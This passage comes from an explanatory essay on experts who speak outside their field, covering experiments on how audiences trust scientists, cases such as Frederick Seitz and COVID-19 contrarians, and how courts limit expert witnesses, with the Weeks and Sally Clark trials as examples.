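This reasoning is only as reliable as the listener's original belief, and much of the disagreement about abortion is about morality, which medical training doesn't settle. It also can't explain why people in Güngör and colleagues' study rated the researcher's academic background as more relevant to abortion when the researcher agreed with them. An engineering degree is equally relevant whichever side the engineer takes. This effect was much smaller than the effect on trust, but it suggests that people partly decide whom they like and then find qualifications to justify it.

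### Scientists who take political sides

If people judge experts by whether they agree with them, scientists who reveal their politics should lose credibility with the other side. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, examined the Twitter posts of 97,737 American academics from 2016 to 2022 and found that 44% had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate action, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of ordinary American users.

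The researchers then showed each of 1,704 Americans profiles of five invented scientists. Each scientist had a randomly chosen field, university and rank, along with a Twitter biography and a real tweet that signalled their politics. People rated strongly Republican scientists 39% less credible than neutral ones, and strongly Democratic scientists 11% less credible. They rated moderate Republicans 9% less credible and moderate Democrats 7% less credible. A second experiment with 2,000 people gave almost the same results.

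Partisan scientists lost credibility mostly with people from the other party. Democrats rated strongly Republican scientists 60% less credible than neutral ones, and Republicans rated strongly Democratic scientists 26% less credible. Republicans rated moderately Republican scientists slightly more credible than neutral ones.

In a survey of 128 scientists, respondents thought it more acceptable for scientists to express opinions within their expertise than on unrelated topics. They also expected opinions outside a scientist's expertise to damage their reputation a little, and opinions within it to help slightly.

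Alabrese and colleagues found no detectable difference in credibility between scientists who tweeted about their own field and those who tweeted about another. They assigned the scientists' fields at random, but they hadn't designed the experiment to test this comparison, so it is only weak evidence that people ignore fields. The tweets also mainly signalled which party the scientist supported, so people may not have read them as expert claims at all.

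Scientists can also lose credibility when they speak within their field. In another task, every invented scientist was an economist, and some tweeted about politically charged economic research. Republicans found economists less credible when the research conflicted with their own views, particularly if the economist also gave a sign of being left-wing. Democrats found economists more credible for sharing research that fitted their own views.

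Advocacy does not always reduce scientists' credibility. *Controversy matters* found that scientists who recommended uncontroversial solutions were generally more credible than those who only provided information. Alabrese and colleagues also mention a 2017 experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, in which advocacy hardly affected climate scientists' credibility unless they supported nuclear power.

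These results are compatible if audiences discount experts mainly for taking the other side in a dispute, rather than for going beyond the facts. Almost everyone wants a doctor's advice on how to avoid flu. The doctor may technically be trespassing if that advice depends on what schools or employers can realistically do, but I doubt that many people would notice, and none of these experiments tests whether they would.

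### Fame from another field

People in these experiments knew the invented experts only from the few lines they read about them. The best-known trespassers were famous for achievements in another field, so people might discount a Nobel Prize winner less than an unknown microbiologist. According to *The Big Man Mechanism*, research on university sports teams found that prestigious members were the sort of people others went to for advice on many topics.

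*Trusting the experts* (Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan, 2021) tested whether prestige carries over from one subject to another. The researchers put 397 people into groups to play an online quiz with 100 questions on geography, art history, languages and estimating weights. Players could answer a question themselves or copy another player's answer. In the first round, those who chose to copy could see how well the others had scored on the topic, and they usually copied the highest scorer. The researchers measured a player's prestige by how often others had copied them.

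In the second round, players could no longer see scores. Those who wanted to copy someone had to choose which of two kinds of information to see about the others. Some groups could see each player's prestige (how often others had copied them) on either the current topic or a different one, and they chose the current topic about 95% of the time. Other groups could choose only between prestige on a different topic and a meaningless identification number, and they chose prestige about 89% of the time.

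Players in these last groups also copied less, on 7% of questions compared with 14% to 20% in the other groups. This looks like a sensible discount. Players preferred the relevant kind of prestige, but when they had nothing better they fell back on the other kind and relied more on their own judgement.

Participants were right not to ignore prestige from other topics, because people who did well on one topic tended to do well on others. First-round scores in art history even predicted second-round scores in geography slightly better than first-round geography scores did. General knowledge probably helps with every topic in a quiz like this. It would help a chemist like Linus Pauling much less with cancer, so someone who learned from quizzes how far to trust a clever person could trust him too much. Brand and colleagues suggest that people who know little about science may see a physicist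 and a biologist as experts in the same subject.

Nobody in the quiz saw a star from another topic beside a little-known specialist in the right one. No published experiment seems to directly compare a famous expert from outside the field with an obscure one from within it. In such an experiment, some people might hear a Nobel-winning chemist and an unknown cancer specialist make opposite claims about the same treatment, while others hear the same claims from two unknown experts. Researchers could then separate the effect of the chemist's fame from that of the chemist's field.

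The second study by Güngör and colleagues allows a rough guess at the result. A relevant degree increased trust by 0.53 standard deviations and a public following by only 0.09, so popularity alone would not make up for the wrong degree. But a scientist like Pauling also has awards from other scientists, worth 0.41, and often a degree from a famous university, worth 0.11. Together with the following, these add up to 0.61, slightly more than the relevant degree.

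These figures suggest that audiences would give about equal weight to an award-winning outsider and a little-known insider who had studied the question for equally long. This assumes that the effects add together and that a prize for work in another field counts as much as the awards in the study. People might give such a prize less weight, but a Nobel Prize is also much more impressive than anything in the study's short biographies.

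## Why do some experts persuade people outside their field anyway?

In the experiments, most people discounted an outsider's claim when they saw the speaker's job title beside it. To do the same outside a laboratory, people have to find out what the speaker's field is, notice that the question lies beyond it, and want an accurate answer more than one they like. The abortion experiment tested only the third condition, because everyone knew what each researcher had studied. People in that experiment trusted an engineer who agreed with them more than a doctor who didn't.

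### Frederick Seitz's title

Seitz was a pioneer of solid-state physics, the study of how crystals, metals and semiconductors behave. He was president of the National Academy of Sciences from 1962 to 1969 and of Rockefeller University, a centre of medical research, from 1968 to 1978. He then advised the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds on a programme that gave tens of millions of dollars to medical research. In 1994 he wrote that there was no good scientific evidence that moderate exposure to second-hand smoke was dangerous under normal circumstances.

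Levy notes that tobacco companies paid for research partly to cultivate friendly experts and partly to draw attention to real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. Studies of those causes could be perfectly sound and still mislead, and a lay reader would have needed to know a good deal about cancer research to see how.

Seitz also helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that began disputing the science of global warming in the late 1980s. In 1996 the United Nations' climate panel reported that the evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". Seitz, who had taken no part in the report, accused the scientists responsible of corrupting peer review when they revised one chapter. On the climate science blog RealClimate, the chapter's lead author, Ben Santer, rejects the allegations of misconduct as baseless. Seitz's accusation was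 about procedure, which a former president of the academy seems well qualified to judge, so readers who would have discounted a physicist's opinion of the climate had less obvious reason to discount the accusation.

Two years later, American scientists received a petition against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty to limit greenhouse gases. Seitz signed the covering letter as past president of the National Academy of Sciences, and the enclosed article looked like a paper from the academy's journal. The academy announced that it had nothing to do with the petition. By 2008 the organizer was reporting more than 31,000 signatures from people in many fields, about 9,000 of them with doctorates.

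Seitz's title, "Past president of the National Academy of Sciences", was true and impressive, but readers couldn't learn from it that he was a solid-state physicist. Nobody knows how many people signed the petition because of him, so it is better evidence that a title can obscure an expert's field than of how many people the title persuades.

### COVID-19 and boundaries that are hard to see

Some of the scientists who made false claims about COVID-19 had qualifications that sounded right for the subject. Croce and Marsili (2025), in *Misplaced trust in expertise*, discuss four of them:

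- Luc Montagnier, a virologist, shared the 2008 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for discovering HIV.
- Robert Malone, a physician, did early research on the mRNA technology behind some of the vaccines. He repeatedly misreported data on their side effects, and reached a huge audience through the podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience*.
- Judy Mikovits, who has a doctorate in biochemistry, said in the film *Plandemic* that masks "activate" the virus.
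- Michael Yeadon, a respiratory pharmacologist and former vice president at Pfizer, suggested that the vaccines were an attempt at mass depopulation.

Croce and Marsili call these people rogue experts rather than trespassers. A rogue expert is competent in a field but systematically makes claims in it without adequate support. An expert can be wrong without being rogue. In 1877 the astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli reported straight lines on Mars, which turned out to be an illusion, but he wasn't rogue because other astronomers reasonably accepted what he had seen through the telescopes of the time. Percival Lowell counts as rogue because he then insisted, without adequate support, that intelligent aliens had dug irrigation ditches there.

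Malone could be judged differently if fields are defined as narrowly as Ballantyne defines them. Developing a vaccine technology takes different skills from working out whether a vaccine caused a rare illness, which is a job for epidemiologists and statisticians. Philosophers also disagree about how to classify Andrew Wakefield. Watson calls him a clear trespasser, while Croce and Marsili use him as an example of an expert who misrepresented his opinion for money. A parent watching the news has little chance of classifying Wakefield if specialists in expertise can't easily do it.

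Listeners who don't notice that an expert has left their field have no reason to discount what the expert says. If Croce and Marsili are right that these four were speaking within their fields, even discounting every outsider perfectly would not have protected listeners from them. Other warning signs existed, such as accusations of scientific misconduct against Mikovits, but people who already distrusted the authorities could take the accusations as proof that powerful people wanted to silence her.

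### Answers people want to hear

Shiva Ayyadurai, an engineer with no expertise in virology, should have been easier to discount. Croce and Marsili treat him as a plain trespasser. He became prominent during the pandemic by claiming, among other things, that vitamin C and hydroxychloroquine could cure COVID-19. His claims appealed to people inclined towards conspiracy theories, who may not have cared much what he had studied. The example is imperfect because his doctorate is in biological engineering, which could sound close to medicine.

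Some philosophers think misinformation spreads mostly because it suits what people already want to believe. They call it "expert shopping" when people choose experts who match their opinions, politics or identity. Watson (2025) gives this view some support in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, arguing that on some issues political affiliation predicts trust in experts better than signs of trustworthiness do. In the early 1970s, American conservatives were more likely than moderates or liberals to have a great deal of confidence in science. By 2010 they were the least likely, and the fall was steepest among conservatives with degrees.

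Watson also describes a British study in which people made fairly reasonable estimates of how safe a genetically modified food was. When they heard that the government was satisfied it was safe, their confidence dropped sharply. An audience like this could even trust an expert more for speaking from outside the field, because distance from the official experts looks like independence.

Croce and Marsili accept that expert shopping happens but deny that it explains every case, since real credentials can also mislead a responsible person. They also note that 76% of American adults in 2016, and 77% in 2021, had confidence in scientists to act in the public interest, which counts against the idea that people have stopped trusting experts. But people who shop for an expert still want an expert, so these figures don't show how many people are shopping and how many have made an honest mistake.

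Telling a speaker's followers that the speaker works in another field could separate those who had honestly mistaken the speaker's expertise from those who wanted an expert who agreed with them. The first group should trust the speaker less, while the second should keep following the speaker or find another expert who agrees with them.

### How often audiences meet contrarians

Audiences can only believe or discount the people they hear from. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019, Nature Communications) searched about 100,000 media articles to compare how often they named 386 contrarians, who dispute the consensus on climate change, and the 386 most-cited authors in about 200,000 papers on the subject. The contrarians came from three sources: speakers at conferences of the Heartland Institute, which opposes the consensus; a contrarian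 report's lead authors; and people profiled on DeSmog, a website that tracks climate disinformation.

Only 224 of the contrarians had published even one of those papers, so the researchers also compared these 224 with the 224 most-cited scientists:

| Articles that named someone in the group | Contrarians | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| All 386, all outlets | 26,072 | 17,530 |
| All 386, 30 mainstream outlets | 2,482 | 2,463 |
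| Published 224, all outlets | 16,670 | 15,896 |
| Published 224, 30 mainstream outlets | 1,619 | 2,235 |

Contrarians appeared in 49% more articles than the scientists overall, but in only slightly more in the mainstream outlets. When the researchers also left out the unpublished contrarians, the scientists appeared in 38% more articles. But the published contrarians got far more attention relative to their research, averaging about 15 media articles for each scientific paper, compared with about one for the top scientists.

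The climate scientist Judith Curry, who was on the list of contrarians, called the study the worst paper she had ever seen in a reputable journal (Curry 2019, *The latest travesty in ‘consensus enforcement’*). She objected that it compared scientists with a group that included politicians and journalists, relied on an activist website to decide who was a contrarian, and treated citations as a measure of expertise on the causes of climate change. Some of the names on the list also look wrong. According to Curry, Scott Denning strongly supports the consensus and had gone to a Heartland conference to say so.

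In *Addendum*, Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2020) agree that the study's main limitation is the mixed make-up of the contrarian group. They report that eight people qualified for both groups. Some of the eight shared a name with a prolific climate scientist, but a few had made considerable contributions to climate research. The researchers left all eight among the contrarians and say that moving them would not change the main findings, which is plausible for eight people out of 386.

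A more serious problem is that the way the groups were chosen accounts for part of the result. People get onto DeSmog or a conference platform by being publicly active, while the scientists qualified only by being cited. Petersen and colleagues concede that it would be circular to conclude from such groups that contrarians get more coverage or that scientists have more authority, and say they are comparing the two kinds of prominence. But the figure of 15 articles per paper depends on how both groups were chosen, so it probably exaggerates the difference.

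The counts also don't measure whether readers believed anyone. The researchers read 2,256 articles from six large news organizations more closely and found that most only mentioned the person, and that contrarians were rarely quoted about science. In UC Merced's *Media Creates False Balance on Climate Science, Study Shows*, Petersen said "It's time to stop giving these people visibility", a stronger claim than these data justify. An *Author Correction* (2019) removed individuals' names from the figures.

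Readers of mainstream media saw these contrarians about as often as the 386 most-cited scientists, though they would also have seen many scientists outside that group. Someone who reads one quotation from each side may well think specialists are evenly divided. Curry adds that scientists who explain climate change to the public often have to go beyond their own specialism, since the subject has so many subfields. A reader who tries to discount people speaking outside their specialism may therefore find some on both sides.

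### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between rival experts the novice/expert problem. The viewers DiPaolo worries about cannot check an expert's model, but they may be able to check the expert. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence they could use:

- The experts' arguments. A novice usually can't judge the technical claims, but can notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't.
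- Agreement from other experts.
- Appraisals by people qualified to judge experts, including degrees and professional accreditation.
- Interests and biases. In a 1999 analysis of research on new cancer drugs, 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors.
- Track records.

Agreement is worth less than it seems if the experts copy one another. Suppose two experts, $X$ and $Y$, both endorse a claim $H$. Goldman shows that their combined likelihood ratio is

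$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

The left-hand fraction measures how strongly $X$'s word alone supports the claim. The right-hand one compares how likely $Y$ is to agree with $X$ when the claim is true and when it is false. If $Y$ follows $X$ equally often in both cases, that fraction is 1 and $Y$'s agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of a thousand followers who believe whatever their guru says.

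This is another way the discount can fail. The imaginary adviser's word had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 outside the adviser's field and 9 within it. A listener who hears six such outsiders and discounts each one correctly, but treats them as independent, will multiply six ratios of 1.5 and get 11.4, which is higher than the ratio for a single specialist. Belief in a claim that seemed 20% likely then rises to 74%. If all six are repeating the same source, it should rise only to 27%.

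In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle does seem too strong when the listener doesn't know how reliable the guru is. If the followers checked the guru's past predictions before joining, their number is some evidence that the guru is worth listening to.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Most people can't tell now whether the prediction is right, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to. If an astronomer's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a novice can conclude that the astronomer knows something, even without understanding how the astronomer makes them.

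### Levy's objection

Levy agrees that people use all these kinds of evidence, but he argues that novices can't use them well enough to settle a lasting dispute, because each kind eventually raises a question that takes expertise to answer.

Climate change shows how hard it is for a novice to judge between experts. A well-prepared contrarian may win a debate against a better scientist who is a worse debater. If the novice points out that nearly all climatologists agree, the contrarian can call it groupthink, and the novice would need detailed knowledge of the field to tell healthy reliance on colleagues from conformity. Credentials don't settle the question either, because some contrarians, such as Seitz, have strong ones. If the novice mentions oil money, the contrarian can reply that climate scientists need grants.

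Even track records can be disputed, as when contrarians say that someone has manipulated the temperature data. Honest experts also disagree about what happened. Some researchers have linked the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths, but others find that overall death rates tend to fall in recessions. If experts can't agree on how many people died, a novice can hardly check whose forecast was right.

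Levy concludes that a novice who tries to decide which side is right is doing something very like trespassing, because the judgment takes expertise the novice lacks. The same applies when a novice discounts a speaker for trespassing, because Levy says the novice must then judge where one field ends and whether skills from another carry over.

The criteria could not settle, for example, whether to vaccinate children against COVID-19. In September 2021, the British government's vaccine advisers declined to recommend vaccinating all healthy children aged 12 to 15, while American health officials recommended it. Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik, in *Expertise, Disagreement, and Trust in Vaccine Science and Policy* (2025), argue that Goldman's list would have been of little use to a parent. Both sides could have had similar credentials and track records, and many other experts who agreed with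 them. Watson says everyone should suspend judgement when well-placed experts disagree. That is reasonable advice about what to believe, but parents still had to decide whether to vaccinate.

Levy thinks people who choose the right experts mostly do so because they already trust the right institutions, and they extend that trust from a university or journal to the people it endorses. Climate sceptics also check credentials, but they start by trusting different institutions. Levy would therefore rather improve the information people encounter, for instance by giving reliable news sources a wider reach, than teach people to use a checklist.

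### How much a novice can tell

Levy's argument is about disputes that persist. He says that where one of Goldman's criteria is useful, people have usually used it already. But this means that the remaining disputes, like famous trespassers, are a biased sample. They leave out the cases where people looked up a speaker, found that his expertise was in another field, and disregarded him.

Recognizing that a physicist is not a cancer specialist also takes much less expertise than judging a claim about cancer. The Australians who read about dissenting professors could usually tell which were outside their field. Levy's advice depends on this ability, since he says we should normally treat trespassers as unreliable when they contradict a field's experts. His objection is much more convincing for a virologist who discusses vaccine safety than for a physicist who discusses smoking.

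The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic than Levy about credentials, which she says people can find with a Google search. She would trust a person with a doctorate over one with a master's degree, an active researcher over both, and a winner of major grants and awards most of all. This ranking is useful as long as the awards are for work in the relevant field, since otherwise it would place Seitz near the top on tobacco.

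Watson thinks credentials and track records are useful for choosing an accountant or a carpenter but become less reliable as the stakes rise. This is probably because more people then have a motive to fake them or hire someone who has them. He suggests asking an expert you already trust in a neighbouring field. A family doctor may never have run a vaccine trial, but probably knows more than the patient about who has. People without such a contact may have to suspend judgement.

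### When the discount is likely to hold

Audiences are most likely to discount a speaker when the speaker's field is obvious and far from the question, they have no stake in the answer, and a specialist is there to disagree. A microbiologist who disputes a finding about birds will probably persuade few people. Audiences should also be better at discounting such speakers where mistakes show quickly, because they can then learn whom to ignore.

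The discount is least likely to hold when an eminent person from a neighbouring field tells people something they were hoping to hear. It can also fail when so many outsiders make the same claim that they seem to confirm one another. The discount depends on all three conditions being met at once, so it is less reliable than any one of them. If each condition held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three would hold only about half the time.

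Journalists can help audiences recognize when experts are speaking outside their field by naming that field instead of a prize or a former office. If Seitz's letter had said "solid-state physicist" under his name, some recipients might have hesitated to sign. Those who already wanted the Kyoto Protocol to fail would probably have signed anyway.

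## How do courts keep expert witnesses within their field?

Before an expert witness gives an opinion, the judge decides whether they are qualified to give it, so jurors do not have to work out for themselves when an expert has left their field. An ordinary witness may mostly describe only what they saw, heard or did, such as seeing a man run from a burning shop. Only an expert may give an opinion that requires special knowledge, such as that someone started the fire with petrol. The opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to argue that the witness is not qualified to give that opinion.

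Courts have good reasons to be stricter than other audiences. A mistake can send someone to prison, and in the United States each side pays its own experts, who may be tempted to say more than they know. Jurors usually know nothing about the witness beyond what they hear in the courtroom, and judges forbid them to look anything up. Jurors also know that the court has accepted the witness as an expert, so Satta thinks it is rational for them to defer, even against their own intuitions.

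### The trial of Curtis Weeks

Satta's main example is a Texas prisoner, Curtis Weeks, who had HIV. In 1988 he tried to escape while guards were moving him between prisons. He said he was "going to take somebody with him" and spat twice in a guard's face. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, which in Texas requires an act that could have caused death. Saliva does not transmit HIV, and nobody has ever caught it from being spat on. But the judge let four people testify as "experts on HIV":

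| Witness | Background | What the witness told the jury |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Dowell, for the prosecution | Infectious diseases physician | Doctors were uncertain, and the risk was "low but certainly not zero" |
| Paul Cameron, for the prosecution | Psychologist who spent time reading about HIV | Most experts accepted about ten cases of transmission through saliva |
| Lorraine Day, for the prosecution | Orthopaedic surgeon who had begun researching AIDS on her own | There were documented cases |
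| Richard Pollard, for the defence | Virologist who directed research on HIV | Nobody had ever shown transmission through saliva, where the virus is inactive |

The jury convicted Weeks. A Texas appeals court upheld the verdict because the jury "chose to believe" the witnesses who said that saliva could transmit the virus. Two federal courts left the conviction in place.

Cameron and Day were plainly trespassing, and Satta argues that the judge should have stopped both from testifying. Satta would have admitted Dowell, who had the right specialism but no record of research on HIV, and left the defence to expose the gaps in his knowledge. Weeks might still have been convicted, because Dowell would still have told the jury that the risk was above zero. But the jurors would have heard a hesitant specialist against a confident one, instead of three witnesses against one.

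### Rule 702

Federal judges in the United States decide whether to admit expert evidence under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. A witness can qualify through "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education", so a mechanic without a degree can be an expert on brakes. The side that calls the witness must also show that, more likely than not:

- the witness's specialized knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a fact;
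- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

Before 1993, many judges used a test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), under which they considered only whether scientists in the relevant field generally accepted a technique. The Supreme Court replaced it in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. The ruling required trial judges to decide for themselves whether an expert's method was reliable. They could ask whether anyone had tested it, whether other scientists had reviewed it, how often it gave wrong answers and whether scientists in the field accepted it.

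The Court also said that expert evidence has to fit the question in dispute. In its example, an astronomer's evidence that the moon was full can help a jury decide whether a certain night was dark, but not whether somebody behaved irrationally, unless there is good reason to think that full moons make people behave irrationally.

When the *Daubert* case went back to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, the judges again excluded the families' experts. They gave great weight to whether witnesses were testifying about research they had done independently of the lawsuit. None of these experts had studied the drug's effect on limb defects before lawyers hired them. Satta points out that this standard is stricter than requiring expertise in the right field.

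In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on PCBs, chemicals he had handled at work. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice injected with huge doses. The Supreme Court allowed the trial judge to exclude the experts because the gap between the data and their opinion was too wide. It also told appeals courts to overturn a trial judge's decision about expert testimony only for an abuse of discretion. Two judges can therefore reach opposite decisions about similar witnesses, and an appeals court may uphold both.

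*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's task to experts who rely on experience instead of science. Dennis Carlson, a tyre specialist, had looked at and felt a burst tyre and concluded that it was defective. The trial judge accepted his qualifications, which included ten years at Michelin, but doubted that his method could distinguish a defect from ordinary misuse. The Supreme Court upheld the decision to exclude his testimony. It said that an expert in court must show the same intellectual rigour as an expert at work in the relevant field.

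The latest change to Rule 702 came in 2023. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had been treating the rule's requirements as matters for the jury to weigh. A judge who thought a method had only a 40% chance of being reliable, for instance, might admit the evidence and let the other side attack it. The amendment added the words "more likely than not" to make clear that the judge must exclude such evidence.

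Most of this case law concerns methods. As Satta says, American judges and scholars have paid less attention to whether the witness is an expert in the right field, although the law requires that too. The two requirements are separate, because a witness from the wrong field can use a sound method and a well-qualified witness such as Carlson can use a poor one.

### Matching the witness to the question

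Judges who examine a witness's field have to decide how narrowly to define it. In *Berry v. City of Detroit* (1994), a lawsuit over a fatal police shooting, a former sheriff told the jury that the city's failure to discipline its officers had led to the shooting. A federal appeals court held that the trial judge should have excluded this opinion, because years in law enforcement had not taught the sheriff how a disciplinary policy affects the later behaviour of thousands of officers.

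The judges used bumblebees to explain the problem. An aeronautical engineer might be able to tell a jury how bumblebees fly. A beekeeper knows no more about the principles of flight than the jurors do, but has watched enough bumblebees to testify that they always take off into the wind. The beekeeper is therefore qualified to answer only the second question. The judges were in effect using Ballantyne's narrow sense of a field.

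Courts do not always require an expert to be a specialist. *Gayton v. McCoy* (2010) concerned a woman with heart disease who died in an Illinois jail after several days of vomiting. Her family's expert was Corey Weinstein, a doctor who specialized in prison medicine. The trial judge excluded his opinions on the cause of her death because he was not a heart specialist. The appeals court agreed that he could not say her heart medication would have saved her, since that took knowledge of cardiology and pharmacology. But it held that he could say that vomiting, together with the drugs she took to remove fluid, might have disturbed her heartbeat, because any competent doctor knows that vomiting depletes the body's salts.

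This discount is more precise than most audiences could manage. A television viewer would probably either trust Weinstein because he was a doctor or distrust him because he was not a cardiologist, and apply the same judgement to everything he said. The appeals court had time to consider each claim separately, and lawyers on each side explained what each claim required. Even so, the trial judge had got part of it wrong, and most trials never reach an appeals court.

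### The English duty to speak up

English courts place more of the responsibility on the witness. In 1993 Mr Justice Cresswell decided a dispute over the *Ikarian Reefer*, a ship whose insurers accused its owners of arranging for it to run aground and catch fire. Cresswell thought that some of the experts had misunderstood their role, which had made the trial longer, so he listed their duties, including making it clear when a question fell outside their expertise. The Court of Appeal later overturned his conclusion about the ship but approved the list.

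The procedure rules now include these duties. In civil cases, experts must help the court on matters within their expertise, and this duty overrides any obligation to the people who pay them. They must say when a question falls outside that expertise and when they cannot reach a definite opinion. In criminal cases, experts must define their area of expertise in their report and in the witness box, and must tell the court when a question goes beyond it.

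English law requires expert witnesses to say when a question falls outside their expertise. This has an advantage over waiting for an objection, because the witness often knows the limits of their knowledge better than anyone else in court. But the duty works only if the expert notices when a question is beyond them.

### Roy Meadow and Sally Clark

Sally Clark was an English solicitor whose first son died in 1996 at 11 weeks old and whose second died in 1998 at eight weeks. Prosecutors said that she had killed both. At her trial in 1999, the prosecution called Roy Meadow, an eminent paediatrician known for his work on child abuse. He told the jury about a large study of cot death, which is the sudden death of a baby for no reason that doctors can find. In a family like the Clarks, who did not smoke, had a wage and had a mother over 26, the study put the risk at 1 in 8,543. For two such deaths,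 Meadow gave a figure of 1 in 73 million:

$$\frac{1}{8{,}543} \times \frac{1}{8{,}543} \approx \frac{1}{73{,}000{,}000}$$

Based on Britain's roughly 700,000 births a year, Roy Meadow said that two cot deaths in a family like Sally Clark's would happen by chance about once in a hundred years. He compared this to backing an 80-to-1 outsider in the Grand National horse race four years in a row and winning each time. The judge warned the jurors that courts do not convict people on statistics, but the jury convicted Clark by ten votes to two.

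Multiplying the two risks is correct only if the deaths are independent, meaning that one cot death doesn't make another in the same family more likely. Brothers share genes and a home, so whatever made the first child vulnerable may well have affected the second. If one cot death made another ten times as likely (an invented figure), the risk for the second child would be about 1 in 854 and the risk of both deaths about 1 in 7.3 million, ten times Meadow's figure.

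The second error would have been serious even if the figure had been right. A 1 in 73 million chance that an innocent family would lose two babies to cot death is easy to mistake for a 1 in 73 million chance that Clark was innocent. Statisticians call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. Two cot deaths in one family are very rare, but so are two murders, and the jury needed to know which was rarer.

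The statistician Philip Dawid showed what happens when the same crude method is applied to murder. In 1997, seven of the 642,093 babies born in England and Wales died by murder in their first year, or about 1 in 92,000. Squaring this gives about 1 in 8.4 billion for two murders, so the odds of murder against cot death are

$$\frac{1/8{,}400{,}000{,}000}{1/73{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{115}$$

On these figures, a family with two dead babies is about 115 times as likely to have suffered two cot deaths as two murders. But this calculation also wrongly treats the two deaths as independent, for murder as well as cot death. A parent who has killed one child is much more likely than other parents to kill another. Ray Hill, a mathematician at the University of Salford, tried to allow for both kinds of dependence and still found that double cot deaths outnumbered double murders by about nine to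 one. The medical evidence against Clark would therefore have had to be nine times as likely if she was guilty as if she was innocent just to bring the odds to even, and a criminal conviction requires far more than even odds.

Clark lost her first appeal in 2000, when the judges accepted that the statistics were flawed but thought they had mattered little beside the other evidence. The Royal Statistical Society protested the following year. In 2003 the Court of Appeal quashed her convictions, mainly because the prosecution's pathologist had failed to disclose test results showing bacteria in her second son's body, which suggested he might have died of an infection. The judges added that they would probably have allowed the appeal on the statistics too. In their view, presenting the figure had come close to telling jurors that they could be sure of murder before considering anything else.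 Clark had spent more than three years in prison, and she died in 2007.

The pathologist failed within his own field, so trespassing was only part of what went wrong. Meadow trespassed when he interpreted the squared figure for the jury, with the hundred years and the horses, because that took a skill in probability that paediatricians do not necessarily have. Passing on the figure would not have been trespassing. The study's report had already squared it, with a caution that the result ignored other factors that might run in families.

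The defence could have prevented much of the harm by objecting, as could Meadow by telling the jury to ask a statistician. Neither was likely, because everyone in the courtroom was listening for medical mistakes. Explaining why the babies died required both medicine and statistics, but the statistical part took up only a few minutes of a long trial.

In 2005 the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, found Meadow guilty of serious professional misconduct for this mistake and struck him off the medical register. The High Court reversed this in 2006 and held that regulators generally could not discipline experts for what they said in court, because fear of a complaint might stop people from testifying.

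The Court of Appeal rejected that immunity later the same year, so regulators can still act against experts who mislead a court. But it decided by two to one that Meadow's good-faith mistake was not serious professional misconduct. In 2011 the Supreme Court also allowed clients to sue their own expert witnesses for negligence. The threat of punishment may make witnesses more careful, but it can do little about errors they are unaware of.

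### Why a warning is not enough

Gerken's guideline allows experts outside court to comment on another field after a clear warning. Satta argues that expert witnesses, even with a warning, should make no claim outside their expertise that the court would normally accept only from a qualified expert. He makes an exception for routine background questions. Suppose a psychologist who studies colour vision is asked how a defendant's troubled upbringing affected him. If she begins, "This is outside my expertise, but I think", the opposing lawyer should object before she finishes, because the rest of the sentence is inadmissible.

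Jurors may sit through many hours of testimony. Satta thinks they will more easily remember that the psychologist was an expert witness than which of her answers came with a warning. This is plausible, and an experiment could test it. The argument is weaker when a judge decides the case alone, because the judge takes notes and can reread the transcript.

Satta's other argument would apply even to jurors with perfect memories. This kind of opinion is admissible only if the witness is qualified to give it. A juror who knows this will take the judge's silence as a sign that the psychologist is qualified, whatever she has just said about herself. A television interviewer's silence doesn't imply that a guest is qualified, because guests may talk about anything. The argument depends on jurors understanding the rules, and many may not know them well enough to draw the inference.

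He also gives moral reasons. Someone can lose their freedom as a result of a trial, and jurors cannot do their duty properly if the evidence is misleading. Giving an opinion as an expert is also a privilege that most people in the courtroom do not have, and a witness abuses it by speaking outside their field.

The English rules leave some room for the practice that Satta opposes. A witness who says "that is outside my expertise" and stops meets both the English rules and Satta's standard. A witness who says this and then gives an opinion anyway has still met the English duty to make the limits of their expertise clear. An English judge should give that opinion no weight, but a jury may already have heard it.

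A strict ban could exclude useful witnesses, especially when a party cannot afford a specialist for every question. Satta partly avoids this problem by treating trespassing as a matter of degree and asking judges to exclude only significant trespassers. A family doctor who testifies about chronic intestinal disease might be trespassing only slightly. Weinstein's evidence about vomiting would be allowed. The ban then depends on judges drawing the line in the right place, as they already must under Rule 702.

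Satta is fairly optimistic that judges, lawyers and jurors can recognize all but the subtlest trespassing from a witness's credentials and track record. The Weeks trial supports him only in part. Day admitted that she had no formal training in infectious diseases, so the jurors had the information they needed to discount her, but they still convicted. The verdict is a reason to exclude such witnesses rather than trust a jury to give them less weight.

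### What persuades jurors

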